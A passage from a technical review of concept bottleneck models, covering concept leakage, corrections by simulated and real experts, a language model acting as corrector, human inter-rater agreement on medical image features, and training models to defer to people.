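They report less leakage and more reliable corrections. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on CUB, where a soft, jointly trained CBM improved from 70.8% to 72.7%. On AwA2 the changes were small and went in both directions. But CUB is an easier test than a dataset with an incomplete concept set, because its processed concepts are enough to identify the species and a model has little need for leaked information.

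Espinosa Zarlenga argues for controlling leakage in such cases rather than eliminating it. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out about the label and is separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. In the jackdaw example, the model would store the clue about the neck separately from the "black wing" score, so a true answer about the wing would leave the clue intact.

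Separate storage is not enough, because the label predictor might ignore the concepts and use only the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a penalty for wrong labels when every concept has its true value:

L_int = average of L(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the model's internal representation after all its concepts have been corrected, and L is the usual label error. The penalty requires one more run of the label predictor per training step. For a CEM, it increased training time by about 10%.

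The main test used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. Several leaky models stopped responding to corrections on this reduced set, though not necessarily on the full set. A strong penalty made them responsive again. One of these models passed 500 unnamed values to the label predictor alongside the 22 concepts, which gave it ample room for leakage. Before correction, it reached 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained CBM. Its concept predictions were about as good as the independent model's, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected.

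The leaky model also relied on the concepts in much the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.01.

These results show that leakage does not always make a model unresponsive to correction. They also suggest comparing models on their accuracy after correction as well as on how much correction changes it, because a leaky model that loses a few points may still be more accurate than a leak-free model that gains some. However, a user who sees only the named concepts cannot fully reconstruct how a leaky model reached its prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete set of concepts gives only a partial explanation in any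 model.

The case for leakage is weaker when images change after training. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can then interfere with correction and help a model use misleading clues, but sets these dangers aside and treats misleading clues as a general problem of neural networks. A hospital that buys a new scanner would still have to deal with both problems. Training with the penalty also uses only true concept values. IntCEM was trained on true values too, and wrong ones sharply reduced its accuracy, so a model that improves when a perfect expert corrects it still needs testing with an expert who makes mistakes.

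## Simulated experts who are wrong at a known rate

Researchers can give a simulated expert a fixed error rate and measure how much of the benefit of correction remains. Skirzyński and colleagues did this with pictures of fictional robots. They wrote the rule that decides each robot's label, so they could work out why a correction helped or failed, which is rarely possible with pictures of birds or X-rays.

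### The robots benchmark

The models sort robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The robots differ in nine body parts. Seven parts come in two versions, the feet in ten shapes (five pointy, five flat) and the hands in six, which makes 7,680 different robots. The type depends on a score,

s = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5,

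where each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 otherwise. A robot is a Glorp with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2s)). For most robots this is very close to 0 or 1, so someone who knew every feature would name the right type 99% of the time.

The basic concept list contains every feature in the rule except elbows, seven in total. The models' input images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size the detector does no better than chance at detecting knees.

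The researchers chose questions by responsiveness, the probability that the answers would change the predicted label. For a set of concepts S,

resp(S) = Σₐ p(a) × [1 if answers a change the label, 0 if not],

where the sum covers every possible combination of answers and p(a) comes from the detector's scores. If no set within the budget reached a responsiveness above 0.2, they left the robot alone. Otherwise they corrected the set with the highest value. With an unlimited budget, they corrected every concept of the selected robots.

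The corrections came from the true values, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on each concept, and a language model given a picture of the robot.

### Why one correction beat three

The table shows the label accuracy of a standard CBM with the seven basic concepts.

| Corrections per robot | Perfect | 80%-accurate expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
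| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All seven | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

With one correction, the fallible expert raised accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with 7.3 for perfect answers. Her gain fell to 2.1 points with up to three corrections and to 1.5 with all seven. An ordinary neural network that predicted the type directly from the image was 88% accurate, about the same as the CBM with one correction from the fallible expert and better than the CBM with more of her corrections.

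The labelling rule explains most of this. Knees change the likelier type only for robots with flat feet and three of the five 6-point features, or with pointy feet and two of them. These make up 31% of all robots. If the detector is no better than chance on knees, the model is no better than chance on the type of these robots, and overall accuracy is 0.69 × 100% + 0.31 × 50%, or about 84%. Knowing the knees raises accuracy on this group only to about 78%, because the type of half of these robots still depends on elbows, which are not on the list. The table compares the accuracy the rule implies if every other concept is right with the accuracy after up to one correction.

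| Source of the value for knees | Right about knees | Accuracy implied by the rule | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (no correction) | 50% | 84% | 84.5% |
| Language model | 50% | 84% | 83.9% |
| Fallible expert | 80% | 90% | 88.6% |
| Perfect expert | 100% | 93% | 91.8% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the first concept corrected, the robot's knees, which the fallible expert judged much more accurately than the detector did. For the other concepts, she mostly replaced values that were already right, and a fifth of her answers were wrong, so by the break-even rule those questions were not worth asking. The chance that all seven of her answers about a robot were right was 21%.

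The selection rule doesn't prevent this, because it treats each answer as true. Adding a concept to the set often slightly raises the chance of changing the label, even when the detector is nearly certain about that concept. The extra questions were harmless when every answer was correct.

A model can also ignore knees instead of asking an expert about them. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM whose weight on knees could not be negative, which in practice set it to zero. This model was more accurate than the ordinary CBM before correction, but correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the ordinary CBM. The ordinary CBM was ahead after perfect corrections, but could fall behind when the expert made mistakes. Under the labelling rule, a model that ignores knees can reach 91% accuracy without asking anyone, while the ordinary CBM never exceeded 88.6% with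 the 80%-accurate expert.

In a second version of the task, correcting all seven concepts worked slightly better than correcting just one. In this version, 87.5% of the robots are Glorps, and the type depends only on the mouth, feet and knees. The detector is at chance on two of these three concepts, so a second correction can also help. The fallible expert raised the standard CBM's accuracy from 83.9% to 89.8% with up to one correction, 89.0% with up to three and 90.6% with all seven. Perfect correction of all seven gave 97.3%. A model that called every robot a Glorp would be right 87.5% of the time, so the fallible expert's best result is only 3.1 percentage points above that baseline.

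### Models that lose accuracy with the same expert

The researchers repeated the main test with the concept embedding model (CEM), the energy-based CBM and a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which represents each concept by a probability distribution over lists of numbers. The columns for up to one, up to three and all seven corrections show accuracy when the expert is right 80% of the time.

| Model | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All seven | All seven, perfect |
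|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% | 84.4% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 91.0% |

ProbCBM and the energy-based CBM were the most accurate models before correction, but the expert's corrections made both less accurate at every budget. The CEM's accuracy hardly changed. Correction would have looked worthwhile for all three models in a test where the expert answered every question correctly.

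In ProbCBM, a correction replaces the image-based representation of a concept with a learned one for "present" or "absent". The model learns these two representations by matching them to its own detector, so if the detector cannot recognise a concept, the two are almost identical. A correction about knees then removes information from the image and adds almost none. The energy-based CBM predicts the label from the image until someone makes a correction, and from the concepts afterwards. The first few corrections therefore replace a good prediction with one based on concept values that are still partly wrong.

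Concept lists made by people can also be incomplete. The researchers made a second list to imitate annotators who have seen only some of the robots. It replaces "pointy feet" with six specific shapes, because the training images contain only six of the ten foot shapes. In the test images, 40% of the robots have one of the other four shapes, so the truthful answer to all six foot questions is "no" for them. Even after perfect correction of every concept, the standard CBM was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

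With this list, the standard CBM started at 77.6%. The fallible expert raised it to 81.8% with a limit of either one or three corrections, and to 80.5% with all twelve. Perfect corrections raised it to 85.7%, below the ordinary network. The CEM started at 85.8%. The fallible expert raised it to 86.1% with a limit of one correction, but lowered it to 84.6% with a limit of three and 84.5% with all twelve.

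The CEM picked up the missing information about feet, but in a form that its label predictor, trained only on familiar feet, could not use. A separate classifier trained on the CEM's internal numbers for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat 99% of the time. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was right about the unfamiliar ones between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run.

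### A language model as the corrector

Experts are expensive, so a developer might use a language model to check the concepts instead. Skirzyński and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, giving it a sharper, 224-pixel-wide picture of each robot. It answered about 80% of concept questions correctly, similar to the simulated expert. Yet across the two concept lists, the standard CBM recovered 42% of the possible gain with the simulated expert and only 11% with the language model. The 11% combines a small loss on the basic list with a gain of about 3 points on the list with specific foot shapes. In the other three designs, the language model lowered average accuracy on both lists.

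The difference came from the answers about knees. The language model was right about knees only half the time, no better than the detector, so it must have been more accurate than the expert on the other concepts taken together. To test whether knees explained the difference, the researchers swapped only the language model's and the expert's answers about them. After up to one correction on the basic list, accuracy with the language model rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy with the expert fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. Swapping their answers about any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

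A corrector's value therefore depends on her accuracy on the concepts that the system asks about, which her average accuracy may not reflect. Under the labelling rule, someone who is right about knees 90% of the time could bring the CBM to about 91%, even if she guessed at every other body part, as long as the system asked only about knees. A stronger language model might recognise the knees, but the same problem would return wherever it was inaccurate on the concepts that the detector gets wrong.

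### Concepts that machines choose or label

Annotating the training data is also expensive, so some developers take the concept labels from a vision-language model, a model trained on both images and text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a popular method that compares a written description of each concept with each training image and uses the degree of match as the label. These labels are only as reliable as the model that made them, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that CLIP, a common choice, may not reflect which concepts are present in an individual image.

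Skirzyński and colleagues tested three machine-made lists of twelve concepts each. For the first, CLIP labelled the concepts from the list that included specific foot shapes. A language model wrote the concepts in the second, and the third consisted of single words that CLIP ranked. They used a label-free CBM, which needs no human concept labels, instead of the standard CBM. Its accuracy fell with every kind of correction.

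| Concept list | No corrections | Up to one, perfect | All, perfect | All, 80%-accurate expert | All, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP labels | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

The two types of robot are equally common, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A language model's corrections pushed accuracy well below that on the list written by a language model.

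True corrections also lowered the average accuracy of the other designs on all three lists. The CEM lost at most 0.2 points, mainly because the selection rule picked only about 5% of the robots for correction.

The same thing happened on real images from Derm7pt, a set of magnified skin photographs in which clinicians marked seven features used to recognise melanoma. With the clinicians' concepts, inserting the recorded values raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5% after one correction and to 83.8% after all seven. With label-free concepts, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.4% after one correction and was 68.8% after all of them.

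On photographs of 25 CUB species, with crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, correcting every concept raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered a label-free CBM's from 84.8% to 44.5%. The label-free model was therefore more accurate without correction than the standard one was after full correction. The CUB figures come from a single training run. The experiments on both datasets again assumed that the people supplying corrections never made mistakes.

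### "Correcting" a model with its own answers

When a true answer makes a prediction worse, the cause could be the answer itself or the act of inserting it. Skirzyński and colleagues separated the two by giving each model its own answers back. They "corrected" a concept the detector scored at 0.7 to "present", and one it scored at 0.3 to "absent". These corrections agree with the model and add no new information, so any change in accuracy must come from replacing a graded or image-based value with a plain yes or no.

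The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for correction. The figures are averages over the three budgets.

| Model and concept list | Own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, basic list | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| CEM, basic list | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| ProbCBM, basic list | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Energy-based CBM, basic list | −11.2 | −1.6 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP labels | −11.3 | −14.7 |
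| Label-free CBM, written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Label-free CBM, single words | −5.2 | −5.2 |

Correcting the label-free CBMs with their own answers hurt their predictions about as much as correcting them with true answers. On two of the lists, whether the answers were true made no measurable difference. The models had been relying on leakage, which any correction erased.

The results for the basic list also help explain why the fallible expert did so little for the CEM. The CEM lost 16.4 points on the selected robots when answers were inserted, even with none of them improving on the detector's. True answers more than made up for this loss. Answers that are wrong a fifth of the time cause the same loss but bring a smaller gain to offset it. The standard CBM avoids this loss because its label predictor already receives rounded values.

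A developer can run this check before hiring anyone, since it needs only test images with known labels. A large drop means even an excellent expert would start at a disadvantage.

### Tests in which every correction is wrong

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), who introduced the CEM in *Concept Embedding Models*, tested it on CUB and CelebA by making every correction false. They set randomly chosen concepts to the wrong value and counted how many such errors each model could take. The CEM lost little accuracy after a few errors, while standard CBMs deteriorated sooner, whether they used probabilities or rounded values. The researchers suggest that the CEM's list of numbers for the wrong value still contains useful information from the image.

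They also tested a hybrid model with extra unnamed values alongside the concepts. Neither right nor wrong corrections had much effect on it, so its tolerance of expert errors is of little use.

On the robots, the CEM showed the same tolerance to a modest degree. With all seven concepts corrected, the expert's mistakes lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points relative to perfect answers, compared with 6.0 for the standard CBM. But the CEM also gained less from perfect answers, and the standard CBM was more accurate with the fallible expert at every budget. IntCEM, which extends the CEM, seems to lose this tolerance, judging by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' earlier test with wrong answers.

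*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a model that grades students' written answers. Its concepts are seven or eight scores from a marking guide, each with three or five levels. The researchers replaced some scores with the recorded value, a deliberately wrong one or a random one. With the most replacements, wrong and random scores each lowered accuracy by 30 to 45 points on all three datasets, while recorded values left it unchanged or raised it slightly compared with the uncorrected model.

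The losses were so much larger than the gains partly because Zhao and colleagues replaced the scores about which the model was most confident, whereas an uncertainty trigger would select the least confident ones. A true answer then usually repeats what the model has already predicted, and a false one replaces a value that was probably right. The test shows that the grade depends on the concepts, as the researchers intended, but it provides little evidence of what a teacher could achieve by checking the doubtful scores.

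The grading model also has a layer that treats each concept score as a noisy measurement and adjusts it using the related scores. This layer did not prevent the losses. It learned the noise level of the model's own detector, and its training included no information about human errors.

A model could allow for a person's errors if someone had measured how often she makes them. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a convenient starting point. It assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with a typical combination of concepts. A correction makes a class more likely if the class usually has that concept value. This update takes the corrected value as true. One way to adapt it to an error rate e would be to replace the probability p that a class has the concept with

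(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p),

the probability that a user would report it.

Suppose there are two equally likely classes, dark birds and light birds. A black wing appears in 90% of dark birds and 10% of light birds, and the same is true of a black back. If a user reports a black wing and the model treats her report as certain, the probability of a black back rises from 50% to 82%. If the model accounts for her being wrong 20% of the time, it rises to 69%.

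Stress tests in which every answer is wrong are misleading in one respect. Someone who is always wrong about a yes-or-no question is as informative as someone who is always right, because the system could reverse the answers. The least informative corrector is right half the time, as the language model was on knees.

### The limits of a uniform error rate

An expert who is 80% accurate on every concept is easy to simulate, but no real person makes mistakes that way. For example, in the list with six specific foot shapes, a robot has only one kind of feet, yet the simulated expert answers a separate question about each shape. If her errors are independent, she will report two or more kinds of feet on about half of the robots when asked all six questions. A person looking at the picture would choose one shape, and a mistake would usually mean confusing it with a similar one.

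A uniform error rate also produces far too many false reports of rare features. Each of the six foot shapes occurs in 10% of the test robots. Out of 100 robots, an 80%-accurate expert correctly reports a given shape on 8 and wrongly reports it on 18 others, so more than two-thirds of the expert's "present" answers are false. Simulations with many rare concepts may therefore exaggerate the harm of human errors.

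Other simplifications make the simulated expert look better than a real one. It is equally accurate on every robot, however unclear the image, and it never responds with "unsure".

The most important assumption is that the expert is right about knees 80% of the time. According to Skirzyński and colleagues, a person cannot see knees at low resolution any better than the model can. The expert could reach 80% only with a sharper picture or some other source of information. If she had to judge the same 32-pixel image, she would probably be right about half the time, and correction would help no more than it did with the language model.

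## How often real people are wrong or unsure about concepts

The simulated expert in the robot experiments was right about every concept 80% of the time. The equivalent figure for a radiologist is hard to measure because X-rays rarely come with verified correct answers, so medical researchers usually show the same images to several specialists and measure how often they agree. On the kinds of concepts CBMs use, agreement ranges from little better than chance to nearly perfect.

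### Measuring agreement

Two doctors who each call nearly every X-ray normal will agree most of the time, even if neither looks carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of images on which the two give the same answer, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each says "present". A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores*, two readers judged whether chest X-rays showed any abnormality other than tuberculosis. They agreed on 62.86% of the images and would have agreed on 54.59% by chance, so kappa was 0.0827 / 0.4541, or 0.18. Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation extend the idea to larger groups, again with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

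Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues asked 20 experts about 31 features in magnified photographs of moles and melanomas, with five experts reading each photograph. Other specialists had submitted the photographs as good examples of these features. On shiny white streaks, the experts agreed 90% of the time, yet kappa was −0.05. These figures are consistent with 95% of the answers being "present". Chance agreement would then be 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, which makes 90% slightly worse than chance. Gwet's coefficient, an alternative that puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, gives 0.89. A low kappa is therefore a poor guide to the error rate unless the raw agreement is reported too.

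### Skin features

The concepts in Derm7pt come from a seven-point checklist for melanoma. The table shows agreement on four of them in two studies. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists assessed 200 images. In *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016), 130 readers, most of them dermatologists, assessed a total of 477 lesions.

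| Feature | Five dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 130 readers (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Irregular or atypical vessels | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Regression | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Some pairs of doctors agree more. The two observers in *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians* reached kappas of 0.55 to 0.80 on similar features, perhaps because colleagues working on the same study share definitions.

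Much of the disagreement is about fine distinctions. Liopyris's experts agreed 38% to 86% of the time on whether a mole had a typical, atypical, broadened or delicate pigment network, but 100% of the time on whether it had a network at all. Asking only whether a mole has a network would make corrections more reliable, but it would omit information the model needs, because the checklist counts only atypical networks.

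Doctors are also more consistent with themselves than with each other. Forty experienced clinicians took part in the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy (2003), and each person's repeated answers matched well. This suggests that doctors disagree because of lasting differences in how they define a feature, not because of random slips. If so, a dermatologist asked twice would mostly repeat her error, but a record of her past answers could reveal it.

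Carrera and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature was linked to melanoma, and a feature can be informative even when readers often disagree about it. White shiny structures were associated with 2.5 times the odds of melanoma, but agreement on them was only 0.16. An answer of "unable to determine" can also be informative. Readers gave that answer about a lesion's symmetry only 69 times, but 31 of those answers (45%) were about melanomas, compared with 12% of the answers that called a lesion fully symmetrical. A form that records "unable to determine" as "absent" would lose this information.

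### Knee and chest X-rays

Knee X-rays are among the easier cases. *Development of a Rapid Cartilage Damage Quantification Method* reports a kappa of 0.70 to 0.88 for the reliability of OAI's readings of overall grade and of narrowing on the outer side of the joint. *Clinical features of symptomatic patellofemoral joint osteoarthritis* reports kappas for overall grades and bone spurs of 0.49 to 0.76 between readers and 0.81 to 0.98 when one reader scored the same knees again. Readers in this field often score each knee against an atlas of reference images, which leaves less room for personal definitions.

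Chest X-rays are harder to label. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had board-certified radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, most of which are also CheXpert concepts. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between readers.

| Finding | Two radiologists | Two panels of three, by majority | Main source of disagreement |
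|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | Where to draw the line |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | Overlooking it |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | What to call it |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | Only clear cases win a majority |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | 0.30 | Where to draw the line |
| Nodule (small round spot) | 0.18 | 0.37 | All three of the first reasons |

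*Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis* found a similar spread in agreement between two radiologists, from 0.74 for an enlarged heart to 0.31 for consolidation, where material fills part of the lung. These figures are rough because they come from only 60 X-rays.

The direction of the errors also differs between concepts. When one of Duggan's radiologists reported a fracture that the others had missed, the others almost always accepted it after discussion, whereas most disagreements about edema ended in "absent". A radiologist who corrects "fracture" to "present" therefore deserves more trust than one who corrects it to "absent". A single error rate per concept cannot represent this difference, but the Bayesian method of Kerrigan and his co-authors can, because it allows a different error rate for each true value.

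### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement. The two readers who looked for abnormalities other than tuberculosis disagreed on 37% of the X-rays, so they were wrong at least 18.6% of the time on average. If their errors were independent and equally frequent, the rate e would satisfy

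2e(1 − e) = 0.37,

which gives about 25%. An expert who is right 80% of the time is thus a plausible radiologist for a hard question, though a pessimistic one for bone spurs.

High agreement between readers doesn't mean they make few errors, since two readers who miss the same faint fractures agree perfectly. In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, a study of children's chest X-rays in Kenya, the two primary readers agreed well about pneumonia (kappa 0.68) but were only moderately good at detecting it when measured against an arbitration panel. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) found that members of a largely non-expert crowd agreed with each other about blood vessels in moles (median kappa 0.80) more than they agreed with experts (0.73).

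A panel's verdict isn't necessarily correct either. Even after discussion, agreement between Duggan's two panels on nodules was low, with an alpha of 0.33. On one X-ray, radiologists disagreed about whether there was a pneumothorax, and one panel concluded that there was while the other concluded that there wasn't. If a dataset used either panel's verdict as the correct label, the other panel's radiologists would be counted as wrong.

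### How long an answer takes

Kentley and colleagues timed yes-or-no answers about six groups of skin features. Answers typically took 2.5 to 4.3 seconds, several times the 0.7 seconds per concept estimated for CUB. At that pace, seven checklist questions would take 18 to 30 seconds. Assessing a full set of knee features took up to about five minutes on average in *Semi-quantitative weight-bearing assessment of knee osteoarthritis*, although those readers used CT scans, which have far more to examine than an X-ray.

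People took longer on images that divided opinion, and experts took longer than the crowd. Kentley and colleagues suggest using response time as a sign of difficulty. A correction system could record it without asking anything extra and give slow answers less weight. People could also state their doubt through graded answers, but Collins and colleagues point out that these take substantially longer than firm ones.

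### What simulated doubt does to a model

Collins and colleagues began with UMNIST, a dataset they could control. Each case has ten images of handwritten zeros and ones. Each concept is whether a particular image shows a one, and the label is the number of ones. A setting δ controls how unsure the simulated person can be. The person enters a random number between 1 − δ and 1 if the true digit is a one, and between 0 and δ if it is a zero. The researchers also blended each digit with its opposite in the same proportion, so that the image is as ambiguous as the simulated person's answer.

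Standard CBMs and CEMs trained on labels of exactly 0 or 1 both lost much of the benefit of correction, even at low levels of doubt. The CEM's loss was sharp at δ = 0.6, where one answer in six falls on the wrong side of 0.5, so the results there reflect error as well as doubt. Up to δ = 0.5, however, every answer still favours the right digit.

Answers that lean the right way can still mislead a label predictor. Suppose the predictor has learned to add up the ten values. If all ten digits are ones and the person enters 0.7 for each, the total is 7 instead of 10. The real label predictor was a small neural network, but it had also learned from firm values. Part of the loss may also come from the blended images, which make the detector's remaining scores less reliable.

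The researchers then trained models on uncertain labels. CEMs trained at δ = 0.2 or 0.4 performed better with answers at 0.4 or 0.6 than models trained on fully certain labels, so the uncertainty in training did not have to match the user's. Too much uncertainty in training was harmful. When the researchers supplied only half the concepts in training, correcting a standard CBM lowered its accuracy, and uncertain answers lowered it further. Correcting CEMs was safer there.

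Adding artificial doubt to CheXpert gave a similar pattern. The dataset also has real "uncertain" marks on about 5% of its annotations. Corrections helped more when these marks were entered as a number above 0 rather than as 0, and Collins and colleagues attribute this to the model distinguishing "uncertain" from "negative". The benefit is probably overstated, because an "uncertain" mark on a disease already rules out the label "No Finding". Training on the uncertain marks made little difference.

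### What number does "probably" stand for?

The crowdworkers who labelled CUB marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A model needs a number, and nobody asked the crowdworkers what "probably" meant to them. In the earlier crow example, a firm "black wing" gives an 88% probability of crow. If the answer is "probably", the result depends on the number chosen:

| "Probably" read as | Label predictor's total | Probability of crow |
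|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 83% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

Collins and colleagues converted the "probably" answers in CUB to different numbers and gave them to a CEM. The choice of number sometimes changed label accuracy dramatically, both when they picked concepts at random and when they used Skyline, a near-ideal rule that knows the correct label.

Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, gave five radiologists a fixed scale on which "possibly" means 50%, "suspicious for" or "probably" means 75%, and "consistent with" means over 90%. The scale makes the words comparable between people, but it does not guarantee that a radiologist who says "probably" is right 75% of the time.

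People also give a single certainty word, such as "probably", for a whole group of concepts. Someone who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be torn between "dagger" and "pointed" but certain that it isn't rounded. Collins and colleagues call this narrow doubt and would enter, say, 70% for dagger, 30% for pointed and 0% for the rest. Under broad doubt, every value the person didn't choose gets 30%. In a group of ten colours, that adds up to 340%, as if the wing had more than three colours. Correction helped substantially less under the assumption of broad doubt, probably because that assumption made people look less sure than they were.

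Averaging the graded answers for each species worked much better than using one annotator's answers for one photograph. Training the CEM on these averages, with a moderate level of doubt, also made it more robust to individual annotators' answers. But a person correcting the model can't supply such an average, and the averages have the same drawbacks as CUB's majority-vote labels.

### CUB-S: 89 people state their own probabilities

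Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people enter the probabilities themselves, so the researchers don't have to guess what they meant. Participants tick each value that seems plausible and drag a bar to set its probability. The researchers recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person answered all 28 concept groups for two photographs, which produced a dataset of 4,984 graded answers called CUB-S.

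About half of the photographs in CUB-S were ones that both CBMs and CEMs had misidentified in four training runs. The dataset therefore overstates how often the models need help, and probably how hard the birds are to describe. The participants were members of the public, so their error rates are weak evidence of how ornithologists would perform.

Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The researchers measured this by expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a person gives and how often those values are correct. This measure overstates how well calibrated people were, because it includes thousands of easy cases where they correctly gave a value zero probability, such as ruling out purple. Across the group, values that people rated unlikely were present more often than they estimated, and values they rated very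 likely were present less often.

The most common entries were 0 and 100, probably because people rounded to save effort, and there was another peak at 50 because the bars started there. An entry of 100 affects the model the same way as a firm "present", so a graded scale protects the model only if people use the values in between. Some participants also gave percentages that added up to well over 100% within a group, which can be right for a bird with several colours but can also be overconfidence.

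Some of the apparent errors were accurate descriptions of birds that looked unusual for their species. These answers lost marks because the researchers took the average of CUB's original annotations for each species as the correct answer. The researchers also found real mistakes when they checked by hand. People who saw the same photograph often gave very different answers, especially about wing shape and wing pattern. Many also put substantial probability on attributes that researchers drop when they cut CUB's list to 112 concepts, so the model never receives those answers.

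### Replaying the answers to a model

Collins and colleagues then fed the CUB-S answers to CEMs. The models performed poorly, and training on graded CUB labels recovered only part of the lost performance. In this test, Skyline was also given the person's answers in advance. Its first choices raised accuracy quickly, but its last ones lowered it. Some answers corrected wrong predictions, while others made correct predictions wrong. The paper gives examples of both but does not report how common each was.

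Skyline always chose the best remaining question. Its late losses arose because the test made it continue until it had used every answer, including those that could only do harm. Stopping early would have kept the gain. Questions about the colour of the upperparts were often among the last five it chose, so a practical policy might learn to avoid them. The best questions also changed with the model's training, so a list of helpful concepts for one model may not suit another.

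The participants described the birds without seeing the model's scores or its prediction. A real user would see both, and could leave correct scores alone, concentrate on obvious mistakes and notice when an answer made the prediction worse. The replay overwrote the model's scores with the participants' answers whether or not they would have chosen to intervene.

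## Models trained to decide when to ask

When Collins and colleagues replayed people's answers about birds, the model had to accept every answer, including those that made its prediction worse. Learning to defer is meant to avoid this by training the model on records of a person's past answers. For each new case, the model either answers or passes the case to that person. An uncertainty trigger depends only on how uncertain the detector is, but a model trained to defer can also learn that a particular birdwatcher judges beaks well and wing patterns poorly.

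### The basic loss

Let k be the true answer, m the model's answer, h the person's answer and λ a fee for asking her. The loss on one case is

- 1 if the model answers and m ≠ k, and 0 if it answers correctly;
- λ + 1 if the model hands over and h ≠ k, and λ if the person is right.

Suppose that on a certain kind of case the model's likeliest answer is right with probability p and the person is right with probability a. Answering costs 1 − p on average and handing over costs λ + 1 − a, so handing over is better when

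a − λ > p.

This is the earlier break-even rule with a fee, except that a is now the person's accuracy on cases like this one. In the earlier example, the uncertainty trigger sent the expert the murky photographs, on which she was less accurate than the detector. A model that had learned her accuracy on both kinds of photograph would send her the clear ones if the fee was below 0.05, because she was right on 95% of them and the detector on 90%.

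Training cannot minimise this loss directly, because the loss jumps between fixed values and doesn't show which small change to the model would help. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Most of them treat "hand over" as one more possible answer.

### A "hand over" output for every concept

Pugnana and colleagues apply this idea to every part of a CBM. In their deferring CBM, the detector has three outputs for a yes-or-no concept: "present", "absent" and "hand over". The label predictor has one output per species, plus its own "hand over". A prediction then goes as follows:

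1. The detector processes the photograph and picks the largest output for each concept.
2. The person answers the concepts for which "hand over" was largest.
3. The label predictor receives her answers together with the detector's values for the other concepts.
4. It names a species or hands that decision over too.

During training, each concept and the label contribute their own term to the loss. With the standard cross-entropy form, where q is the share of the total that the model gives to each output, the term for a case the person got right is

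−log q(k) − (1 − λ) × log q(hand over),

and for a case she got wrong it is

−log q(k) − λ × Σⱼ log q(j),

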